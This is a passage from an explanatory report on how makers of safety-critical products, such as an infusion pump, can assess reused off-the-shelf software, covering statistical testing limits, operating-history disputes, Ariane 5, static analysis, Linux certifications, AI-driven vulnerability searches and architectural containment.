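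Fixing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

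A supplier's good reputation cannot replace the records either. If a development method has succeeded on n projects out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes out of ten, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fail. This limitation applies to the DUST-EXPERT safety case, which relied partly on suppliers' track records.

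Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Their figure of 114,155 years assumes ten copies of the system are tested at once, and even 10,000 copies would need 114 years. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate future reliability from past fixes. Using data on six experimental programs, they calculated how many faults developers would have to remove before a model predicted aircraft-level reliability. For one program, developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across all six, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

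Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even the aircraft target takes about 1.3 years. They thought this of little use for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second, but it could help the pump's maker a good deal. Suppose that the hospital's server sends four dose settings an hour and that the library must corrupt or lose fewer than 10⁻⁶ settings per hour. At 99% confidence, the maker needs about 18.4 million settings in a row without an error. A test rig that sends ten settings a second would finish in three weeks.

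A rig like that can miss faults that depend on elapsed time, such as a slow memory leak over several months. It also needs an oracle, which decides whether each result is right. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the rig and the oracle had become more important than the number of tests. They also objected that some readers had credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. They had set no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply the same one to a few lines of shutdown code and to a national air traffic system.

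### What prior evidence can add

Most assessors know something about a component before they test it, perhaps from analysing its code or using an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate seems, and this set of probabilities is called the prior. Test results then raise some probabilities and lower others.

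Few experts can state a complete prior they would be willing to defend. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked only for a single limit and the expert's confidence in it. They then looked for the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic assessment of the software. Statisticians call this approach conservative Bayesian inference.

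In one example, an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of doubt means that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is slightly over 1%, about twenty times the expert's limit. Fifty successful demands rule out a system that always fails and improve the worst case to about 1 in 1,750. Further successes cannot bring the worst case below 1 in 2,000, because the expert never claimed anything better.

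The expert can overcome this limit by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. Each success then raises that probability, and the worst-case failure probability keeps falling. An expert might do this for a very simple program that somebody has partly proved correct.

Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared an assessor who treats every failure probability as equally likely with a more cautious one who assigns probabilities only to three broad ranges. Each wants to be about 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands. The first assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure, while the cautious one needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. If one failure occurs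 during the test, the first needs 9,229 demands in total and the cautious one between 52,000 and 63,000. For some choices of range, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

When a test reveals a fault, assessors can repair it but keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair achieved nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright for this approach, which is more cautious than restarting the count at zero. Salako and Muhammad also warn that these calculations treat demands as independent, and that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably.

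Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful to an assessor who already has good evidence of another kind. That evidence is often missing for SOUP, and an engineer who has seen neither the design nor the code has little basis for being 99% sure of any claim about it. The method can't replace the missing evidence, but it can be used to calculate how many extra tests the pump's maker would need without that evidence.

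### Does software need to be that reliable?

Designers can sometimes lower the reliability target. Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, has a software-based protection system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that nuclear experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be justified for a simpler hardware backup. After the reactor was licensed, statistical testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

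In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) questioned the strictest targets more generally. He imagined airliners with 100 critical systems, each failing catastrophically at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, about the lowest rate that tests can demonstrate. The world's fleet would then have some 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The real number was about 40 from all causes, including pilot error, so aircraft software must be far more reliable than tests can prove.

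Part of his explanation is that a software fault, unlike a worn bearing, can be removed from the whole fleet once somebody understands it. Let p_fix be the chance that a failure leads to a successful repair. A fault will then cause an average of 1/p_fix failures across the fleet, however long the fleet stays in service. If only a fraction p_acc of failures end in an accident, N dangerous faults will cause at most N·p_acc/p_fix accidents.

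Bishop applied this to a piece of aircraft equipment with one dangerous fault, a 1 in 10 chance of repair after each failure, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. He expected ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime if airlines ground the fleet during each repair. If they keep flying during repairs that take three months, the expected number of accidents rises to only 0.021. Over 16 million operating hours, that is 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, close to the official target. Without repairs, the rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour.

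The main difficulty is that this is an average over many years. The risk is highest at the start, so early passengers may face much more of it than later ones. Bishop acknowledged that regulators did not accept the argument, and suggested using it as a backup to a claim that the critical code has no faults. A cautious rollout would also help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes later work by Bishop and others on self-driving cars, in which safe operation in an early stage of deployment justifies the next.

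Bishop's model fits SOUP badly because buyers often can't repair the software. Owners of the Alaris pumps waited nearly three years for corrected software after Armis found the flaws in IPnet. While no repair is possible, p_fix is zero and the formula sets no limit on accidents. Bishop also relied on thorough testing and analysis to justify assuming a single dangerous fault, and the buyer of a closed library would struggle to match that work.

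### When does past use count?

Field history is cheaper than testing because other people have already accumulated the hours of use, but it is harder to interpret because nobody planned those hours as an experiment. The pump's maker would have to establish several facts about the library's earlier use before including those hours in the arithmetic above.

| Condition | What the maker has to show |
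|---|---|
| Same version | Every hour counted came from the release that goes into the pump, on equivalent hardware |
| Same use | The library received the same kinds of message, in the same proportions and with similar timing |
| Complete failure reporting | Somebody noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another fault hid |
| Clean starting state | Each run began from a known state, so nothing left over from earlier runs could affect it |
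| No hidden dependencies | The library did not rely on some feature of its old surroundings that the hospital lacks |

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that "same use" means identical use. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode. The supplier's records leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal operation. If that combination occasionally occurs in the customer's data, the program will stop performing its function, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

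Developers can miss hidden dependencies too. In another of their examples, a developer had tried to rule out any use of GPS in a program and assured assessors that it used none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Failure reports need to be detailed as well as complete. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined records that show when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If the log for the pump's pressure sensor recorded only "sensor error", an assessor could not distinguish a false alarm, which annoys a nurse, from a missed blockage, which can injure a patient.

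### The dispute over IEC 61508's guidance

An annex to IEC 61508 offers guidance on judging software statistically from its operating history. Ladkin and Littlewood call the guidance sparse and sometimes misleading. They say it assumes readers are competent in statistics but contains less than a basic course would teach. Assessors told Ladkin that many developers simply wanted to enter their operating hours and read off a safety integrity level (SIL).

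A typical client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3. On the arithmetic alone, this is more than enough. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so each run from switching on to switching off counts as one long input. Hardly any of these sequences will ever occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that future sequences will match past ones. They find the arithmetic much easier to justify for software that returns to a fixed starting state after each job, as many reactor protection systems do.

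*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter that covers the same annex, rejects the idea that an assessor could accept a slightly different use in exchange for slightly lower confidence. Software is full of sharp decision points, so a small change in its inputs can cause a large change in its behaviour. Bishop and Povyakalo are less strict. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, they provide a way to adjust the claim when the mix of demands in testing differs from the mix in service. This is reasonable if the same classes of demand occur in both, only in different proportions, but it would not help with a class that the testers never tried.

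Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the whole approach for most software. The table they reproduce from the annex oddly requires fewer hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence than at 95%. Their main objection is that the chance of failure rarely stays constant. They describe a program that counts its own runs, works for 65,535 of them, and fails on the next when the counter overflows. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020.

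The arithmetic still holds for a single copy with the leap-day fault. From 35,040 clean hours, the rule supports a claim of no more than one failure in about 7,600 hours at 99% confidence. The fault appears about once in 35,000 hours, so the claim is true. Adding up hours from many copies running at the same time can produce a false claim. A thousand copies that run through 2017 accumulate 8.8 million clean hours, which seem to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1.9 million hours. That claim is wrong by a factor of more than 50, and all thousand copies will fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor note that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Makers of mass-market products rely on such totals, so an assessor should ask how long the longest-running copies have run, as well as how many hours the whole fleet has accumulated.

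Littlewood and Strigini replied to such sceptics in 2011 that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that a probability at least makes it visible. In line with the sceptics, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Both camps agree that a large number of hours proves little until someone has checked the conditions under which they were accumulated.

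### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The cause was software that had flown successfully on its predecessor, Ariane 4 (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. Part of it aligned the instruments before launch and continued to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, and operators had used the feature once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

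Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, a value related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit number the program tried to store it in. Programmers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but had protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They had reasoned that the other three could never grow large enough to cause an error, which was true for Ariane 4.

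The specification required the computer to shut down after any error of this kind, on the assumption that the hardware had broken and a backup would take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

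None of this software was SOUP, and the Board praised the programme's engineering and the completeness and traceability of its documents. But the source code contained no reference to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against the new flight path. In 1992 they had decided to use a simulated version of the unit in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the real one already fully qualified.

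The Board saw a definite risk in treating critical equipment as validated "by previous use on Ariane 4". It concluded that a ground test of the real unit, using simulated signals based on Ariane 5's predicted flight, would have exposed the fault.

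## What can be learned by examining the finished software?

A maker can produce new evidence about a component by reading its code, feeding it bad inputs, or deliberately causing faults in the system around it. These methods don't require the original developers' records or a count of past operating hours, but they do depend on how much access the maker has. A maker with only a compiled library can do much less than one with the source code.

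| Method | Access needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality analysis: ranking parts by the harm their failure could cause | Design documents and, preferably, source code | Whether the important parts work correctly |
| Static analysis: examining code without running it | Source code, or machine code with far more effort | Whether the program does the right job |
| Rebuilding requirements | Manuals, published standards and a running copy | What the developers intended |
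| Robustness testing: sending invalid or excessive inputs | A running copy | That every untried input is harmless |
| Fault injection: causing faults on purpose | A running copy and a way to disturb its memory, timing or hardware | How often such faults happen in service |

### Deciding where to look

Engineers use criticality analysis to identify where a fault would be most dangerous, so that they can focus most of their effort there. In the pump's networking library, the code that unpacks dose settings would rank high, and the code that sends usage statistics would rank low.

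*Software Criticality Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2002) ranks the parts of an off-the-shelf product by criticality. The team used Hazops, studies in which a team works through a design and asks what would happen if each signal were missing, late or wrong. They worked from the design documents and a detailed analysis of 100,000 lines of code. The code analysis showed that a ranking based on the documents alone would have been misleading, so even a buyer who obtains a supplier's design documents should check them against the program.

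Such a ranking is useful only if engineers know which parts can affect which others. They can trace visible connections, such as one routine calling another. But in C, a miscalculated memory address can let a trivial routine overwrite the data of a vital one, even though nothing in the design connects them. The team therefore had to search the code for such hidden connections.

### Static analysis of a control system

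*Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) describes an examination of the software in a general-purpose control system that had more than ten years of industrial use and was about to enter a new safety role. The software was the operating system of a programmable logic controller, a computer that runs industrial machinery. It had about 600 files, with over 100,000 lines of C and 20,000 lines of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. Some modules had run for many thousands of hours at many sites, while others had changed recently and had almost no history of use.

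The team had no ready specification of what the code should do, so it looked for behavior that would be wrong in any program.

| Fault sought | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Address or array index outside its own data | One part overwrites another part's data |
| Variable used before it has a value | Unpredictable results or a crash |
| Shared resource claimed but never released | A critical task waits for ever |
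| Misuse of the stack, the memory where routines keep temporary data | A task runs meaningless instructions |
| Run-time error such as division by zero | The program stops or jumps elsewhere |
| Suspicious C, such as "=" where a comparison was meant | The program takes the wrong branch |

Software tools produced the first list of suspected faults. One tool, PolySpace, works out the range of values that each variable could hold, then marks each risky operation as safe, certain to fail or doubtful. It could not handle the larger part of the C code, so the team checked that part with a tool that applies almost 700 rules, and inspected the results by hand. On the remaining 10,000 lines, PolySpace classified only half of the operations as safe or certain to fail, compared with the 85–95% that its maker reported for large programs.

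No special tool was available for the assembler, so the team wrote scripts to find every line that wrote to a calculated address. Engineers then traced each address back through the earlier instructions until they could tell whether the write was legitimate. A buyer without source code could convert the machine code to assembler and do something similar, but wouldn't have the names and comments that help people read a program.

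For every 1,000 lines of code, the tools flagged about 100 possible problems. The analysts dismissed all but about 10, and experts on the product accepted about one of those as genuine. The work took about three person-days per 1,000 lines, or 300 to 360 person-days for the whole system, which is around a year and a half of one engineer's time.

Of the accepted problems, 70% broke good practice without affecting safety or operation. Another 13% were harmless in the current version but could become dangerous after a later change. The remaining 17% were minor safety issues that needed code changes.

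Besides this analysis, the programme to qualify the product included a review of field experience and an "additional analysis" of documents, tools and stress tests. The next table gives each source's share of all the findings.

| Severity of finding | Static analysis | Additional analysis | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical safety | 0% | 2.4% | 14.9% |
| Minor safety | 9.5% | 10% | 11.2% |
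| Significant violation | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Minor violation | 39% | 5.9% | 0% |
| All findings | 55.6% | 18.3% | 26.1% |

Static analysis produced more than half of the findings, but none of the major ones. Most of the faults users had found involved timing, communication protocols or software that nobody had adapted to new hardware, and analysing code structure is poorly suited to finding these. The comparison is a little unfair, because the developers had already corrected the faults from the field before the analysts started work.

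Bishop and colleagues took the small number of serious findings as a reason to be more confident in the product. That is reasonable for the kinds of fault they looked for, but somewhat less so because every tool missed some examples of the errors it was designed to detect, and a bug in one tool left some conclusions in doubt.

They also estimated the software's reliability with Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case formula. The new role required a shutdown process to run for 100 hours with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure, which means a mean time to failure of about 100,000 hours. The software had run for at least 3 million hours, and they assumed about 90 remaining safety-related faults:

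mean time to failure ≥ e × 3,000,000 / 90 ≈ 90,000 hours

This is close to the target, but it assumes that users reported every failure and developers corrected every fault perfectly. The static analysis also could not confirm the figure of 90.

### Working out what the software should do

Static analysis might show that the pump's library never writes outside its own memory, but not that a dose setting arrives complete within two seconds. To test for that, the maker needs the library's requirements. If the supplier has none to share, the maker can rebuild them from manuals, published standards and the library's observed behavior.

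Requirements copied from a program's behaviour will include its mistakes. If a library used in a medical pump silently cuts off long messages, an engineer might record the cut-off as a requirement, and the library would then pass a test of that requirement. The pump's maker can avoid this by first writing down what the pump needs from the library, as IEC 62304 requires for the riskier software classes, and then comparing that list with what the library does. A published standard is also a better starting point than the code, because it was written independently of the program.

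### Bad inputs and deliberate faults

In robustness testing, engineers send the software inputs it should never receive. For the pump's library, these could include messages cut off halfway, messages that state the wrong length, and thousands of connections at once. The library should reject the bad input and keep working, or at least report an error.

Ordinary use can miss faults of this kind for years. In a debate on a mailing list for safety engineers, Paul Sherwood of Codethink, a British software company, pointed out that code not covered by formal tests may still be exercised in use, since Linux runs on billions of devices. Another participant, steve (2024), answered with the example of Heartbleed, a flaw introduced into the encryption software OpenSSL in 2012. Defenders apparently did not discover it until 2014, because no normal traffic triggered it. An attacker triggered it by sending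 a message whose stated length was greater than its actual length, and sending such messages is a standard robustness test.

Testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, since even a 100-byte message has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible contents. They also need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct, to catch failures less obvious than a crash, such as a corrupted dose that looks plausible.

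Fault injection mainly tests the protection around a component. An engineer might corrupt a dose setting just after the library unpacks it, or freeze the library mid-message, and check that the pump sounds an alarm. The results are convincing for the faults the engineer injected but give no evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought of.

### Linux as the large case

The Linux operating system has been the largest test of these methods. Anyone can read its source code and change history. It lacks the requirements, designs and planned safety checks that IEC 61508 expects, because its developers never set out to meet that standard. Sherwood explained in the 2024 debate that they had achieved their own goals without the standard, and that most had never needed to think about it.

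The Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL) tried to certify the base of a Linux system for industrial computers in a project called SIL2LinuxMP. The base included the boot loader, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the root file system and the connections to the C library. OSADL ruled out claiming that the developers had followed the safety standard IEC 61508. It also rejected the "proven in use" argument, because the count of operating hours restarts after even a small change to the hardware or software. That left Route 3 of the standard, the assessment of software whose development did not comply with it.

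In *SIL2LinuxMP*, a set of slides about the project, Mc Guire proposed using a subset of POSIX, a published standard for how programs use an operating system, as the requirements for Linux. A POSIX test suite and data from OSADL's own test machines would show that Linux met them. The project also gathered statistics on how the kernel's developers work and the kinds of bugs they introduce. According to *Kernel DLC Metrics, Statistic Analysis and Bug-Patterns*, the summary of a FOSDEM talk, the team thought traditional testing relatively ineffective for such a complex system and wanted to rely mainly on analysis.

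The project never achieved certification. Dewi Daniels, whose criticism of software statistics appears above, considered Route 3 a sensible choice and asked in the 2024 debate why it had failed. Sherwood replied that he had some understanding of the reasons but that it was not his story to tell, so other teams have no account of what went wrong.

ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), a Linux Foundation project, brings together kernel maintainers, safety engineers and manufacturers to develop shared methods and tools. In October 2026 it took over two established programs, Cregit and Stress-ng, as Goodtech's *Linux dans les systèmes critiques* reported. Stress-ng has several hundred routines for overloading the processor, memory and other parts of a system. Cregit traces the author and history of each fragment of kernel code, which helps to reconstruct part of the missing record, but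 neither program can recover requirements that were never written down.

### Statistical path coverage

Testers usually measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have run. On Linux, the same request can take a different path through the kernel each time, depending on what else the computer is doing. Because nobody can list all the possible paths, testers can't calculate what share of them their tests have covered.

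Engineers on SIL2LinuxMP began work on an alternative called statistical path coverage, described in FOSDEM's *Enhancing testing strategies for critical systems* (2025). Testers repeat a task many times, record the path the code takes on each run, and use statistics to estimate how much behaviour they have not yet seen. *Statistical Test Coverage for Linux-Based Next-Generation Autonomous Safety-Related Systems* applies two such methods to the kernel in an automatic emergency-braking system for cars.

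By the Good–Turing estimate, if f paths appeared exactly once in n runs, the chance that the next run will take a new path is about f/n. If the pump handles 1,000,000 dose settings in a test and 50 paths appear only once, the chance of a new path on the next setting is about 50 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

The method estimates how often the software will take a path not seen in testing. This is not a failure rate, because a new path may be safe and even a tested one may contain a fault. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in the test, so Ladkin and Littlewood's objection to operating-system statistics still applies. Even so, the method improves on ordinary coverage, which does not measure how often untested behaviour will occur.

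### What assessors have approved

By late 2026, outside assessors had examined at least three Linux products against an automotive or industrial integrity level. In May 2025, Red Hat announced that the certification company exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B. TÜV Nord examined EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, from the car-software company Elektrobit. *Tomorrow is now* (Armbruster, 2025) gives an account from emlix, the firm that helped to develop it. Exida reported on the third product, Codethink's CTRL OS, in *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025).

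| Product | Result | What the assessment covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System | Certificate, ASIL B | Selected parts of the kernel, including memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and built-in drivers; three supporting programs (systemd, dbus-broker and Podman); a restricted part of the C library; Red Hat's signed binaries, on the Renesas R-Car S4 chip | The rest of the software; copies that a customer builds from source; the finished car |
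| EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications | Positive technical assessment, ASIL B and SIL 2 | An early working version, with a supervisor that detects when Linux misbehaves | The correctness of Linux itself |
| CTRL OS | Baseline assessment against SIL 3 | The development process and safety case for four functions: real-time scheduling, detecting overrun time budgets, detecting missed deadlines, and stopping processes | Any particular release; test results; hardware; the final assessment |

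The assessor certified Red Hat's operating system as a "safety element out of context", judging it against assumed uses rather than for a particular car. Red Hat lists those assumptions, and a carmaker has to check that they hold. According to CentOS, the community project behind the product, the carmaker is also responsible for certifying its own system on its own hardware. The infusion pump's maker could not simply reuse the certificate, because it covers neither the pump's processor nor medical use.

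Red Hat had to rebuild requirements for existing code. Jones (2025) reports in *It's raining Linux certifications* that Red Hat's engineers extracted them from man pages, the reference manual that comes with Linux, and were working to link each requirement to tests. This makes sense for functions with stable, detailed manual pages, but if a page describes a mistake as normal behaviour, that mistake would become a requirement.

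Elektrobit's approach avoids most of this work because its safety case relies on the supervisor and on a hypervisor, a layer of software that controls Linux's access to the hardware. Armbruster writes that TÜV Nord certified the suitability of systems built this way, but Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* describes the result only as a positive technical feasibility report. Electronics Maker reports that another assessor, TÜV SÜD, has certified the base of the hypervisor to ASIL B, but that certificate does not cover Linux.

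### The dispute over the certificates

The announcement of the CTRL OS result made a broader claim than the assessment did. exida's *Codethink Announces World's First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025) said the assessment validated Codethink's argument for using the system at up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. Moore's report concludes that the process meets the relevant requirements, but lists completing the process and a final assessment as the next step before CTRL OS is ready for SIL 3 uses. The assessors worked mainly from a snapshot of the project's documents. They reviewed the testing plans but did not assess specific test results.

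Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, asked what the assessment meant. He argued that under IEC 61508, a SIL belongs to a safety function, such as stopping a reactor when the pressure is too high, and that software inherits a matching grade, called its systematic capability, from the function it supports. An operating system on its own isn't attached to any reactor or pump, so it has no safety function from which to inherit a grade.

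In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, Sherwood (2025) replied that he understood exida to regard CTRL OS as a safety mechanism that detects a very high share of faults. He also pointed out that assessors in the car industry routinely certify software by itself to ASIL B. Ladkin did not object to general certificates in themselves. He found exida's usual ones clear because they name a device and the safety requirements it is suitable for.

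Ladkin's criticism applies more strongly to the announcement than to the report, which at least names four functions. Those functions could help a pump detect that its dose calculation is running late, but they would not show that the calculation is correct. A carmaker can likewise use Red Hat's certificate as evidence in a safety case, but still has to connect that evidence to braking or steering.

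Exida also allowed Codethink to release modified versions without a new assessment if it follows the approved process and passes regular audits. This is practical for software that changes constantly, but it makes confidence in each new version depend heavily on the process. Redmill and McDermid had questioned whether process is a good guide to failure rates.

The 2024 debate was partly about how much testing is enough. Daniels argued that a safety team should run every line of code at least once. He had reviewed one piece of open-source firmware with 381,512 lines of code and only 5,291 lines of tests. He said that if Linux was as well tested as its supporters claimed, a dedicated team should be able to fill the remaining gaps. Sherwood agreed that everything should be tested, but argued that full coverage guarantees nothing, because software on modern multicore processors can behave differently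 from one run to the next. Daniels saw unpredictable behaviour as a reason to keep such systems out of safety applications, but Sherwood replied that people were already using them there.

A line of code that has never run could contain any mistake, and running it once may not reveal a fault that depends on the timing of two processor cores. A manufacturer that chooses Linux needs evidence about both untested code and timing faults.

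### AI and the search for flaws

AI has made it much cheaper to search reused code for security flaws. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to a model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source code itself and reports some of the flaws it finds.

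By early November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 marked as fixed, along with 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Most of the reports had not reached developers, so it would be wrong to conclude that developers ignored more than 99% of them. In October, Anthropic said that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. The September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) are more informative. Of the 202 flaws that had been fixed and another 2,096 that had been reported to maintainers, roughly one in eleven had been fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds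 that the public count covers only open-source projects, so it misses flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Reports also vary in quality. Curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over networks, is similar to the library in the pump. Its developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true, but VulnCheck questions how Anthropic counted duplicates and withdrawals. A report that curl's developers reject may still describe a real bug, and even a bug that doesn't affect security could matter in a pump if it delays a dose setting.

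AI had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to the same article. A maker that uses Linux has to work out which of them affect the parts in its product, even if it never installs most of the patches. AI can help to write patches too, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models had a low success rate when repairing six serious flaws. Some patches blocked only one way of exploiting a flaw, some passed the tests without removing its cause, and some changed what the program did. In a safety-critical product, such a change could invalidate earlier tests and restart the count of operating hours.

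### How many flaws are left?

The number of flaws found in a program depends on how hard people searched as well as on how many exist. A long list may come from a poor program or a thorough search, and a program may have no known flaws because nobody has looked for them.

Engineers can try to estimate how many faults remain by comparing two searches. Suppose one tool finds 40 faults in the pump's library, a second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second tool found half of the faults the first one found. If its 30 faults are also half of all the faults in the library, the total is 60. Together the tools have found 50 different faults, so about 10 remain.

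This calculation assumes that the tools search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both tools tend to find the easy faults, so their lists overlap more than they would under those assumptions, and the estimate is too low. If neither tool can detect timing faults, for example, the estimate leaves them out.

In the control-system study, two tools searched the same 10,000 lines for variables used before they had a value. Their lists of suspected cases differed, but both included the few that needed correction. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of fault in a small part of the program. The result can't be used to estimate the timing and protocol faults that had caused many of the serious failures in the field.

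## How can a design limit the harm an untrusted component can do?

Testing and analysis leave some faults in a bought-in component, so a designer can assume that it will sometimes fail and arrange the rest of the product so that the failure does little harm. Bishop and colleagues recommended most of the measures below in their 2001 method. The table lists the measures in order of distance from the component, closest first.

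| Measure | Use in the pump | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | The pump uses only the library's receiving functions | Faults in functions that the pump never runs | Faults in the functions it needs |
| Wrapper | Trusted code checks every dose setting from the library | Damaged, late or out-of-range settings | Damage to a setting after the check |
| Partitioning | The library has its own memory and a fixed share of processor time | Stray writes and runaway tasks | Wrong data sent through the permitted channel |
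| Diverse duplicates | Two different libraries receive each setting | Faults in only one of them | Faults that both share |
| Plausibility check | The pump compares tube pressure with the effort of the motor | Readings that contradict other evidence | Wrong values that look reasonable |
| Watchdog | A timer stops the motor and sounds an alarm if a regular signal ceases | Freezes and endless loops | A program that keeps signalling while giving wrong results |
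| External interlock | A separate circuit cuts power to the motor above a set speed | Any computer error that makes the motor run too fast | Doses that are too low, and dangers nobody foresaw |

### Restricting, wrapping and separating

The pump needs the library only to receive dose settings, so its maker can leave out the built-in web server and the remote configuration tools with little loss of function. Deleting these functions is safer than never calling them, because an attacker can sometimes reach code that the pump's own software never uses.

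A wrapper is trusted code around a component that limits which functions the product uses and checks what goes in and out. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list with a fast program that is too complicated to verify, backed up by a slow one that is simple enough to prove correct. The wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. It then goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct whatever faults the fast program has.

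A wrapper can check sorting because a correct answer is easy to recognise. It can't judge a dose setting this way, because 80 ml an hour may be right for one patient and ten times too high for another. It can still detect whether the library has changed the setting if the hospital's server attaches a check code calculated from the setting, a sequence number and the time. Trusted code in the pump repeats the calculation and compares the results. With a 32-bit code, about one in 4.3 billion randomly damaged messages would pass the check. The sequence number reveals lost and repeated messages, and the time reveals late ones. To stop an attacker from forging messages, the code must also depend on a secret key. These checks can't detect a wrong dose sent by the server.

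A wrapper is also vulnerable if it shares memory with the component. The library could pass the check and then overwrite the approved setting by writing to a miscalculated address. Partitioning prevents this by using the processor's memory protection to block any write outside the library's own area. Engineers then no longer have to search the library's code for hidden ways it could affect the dose calculation.

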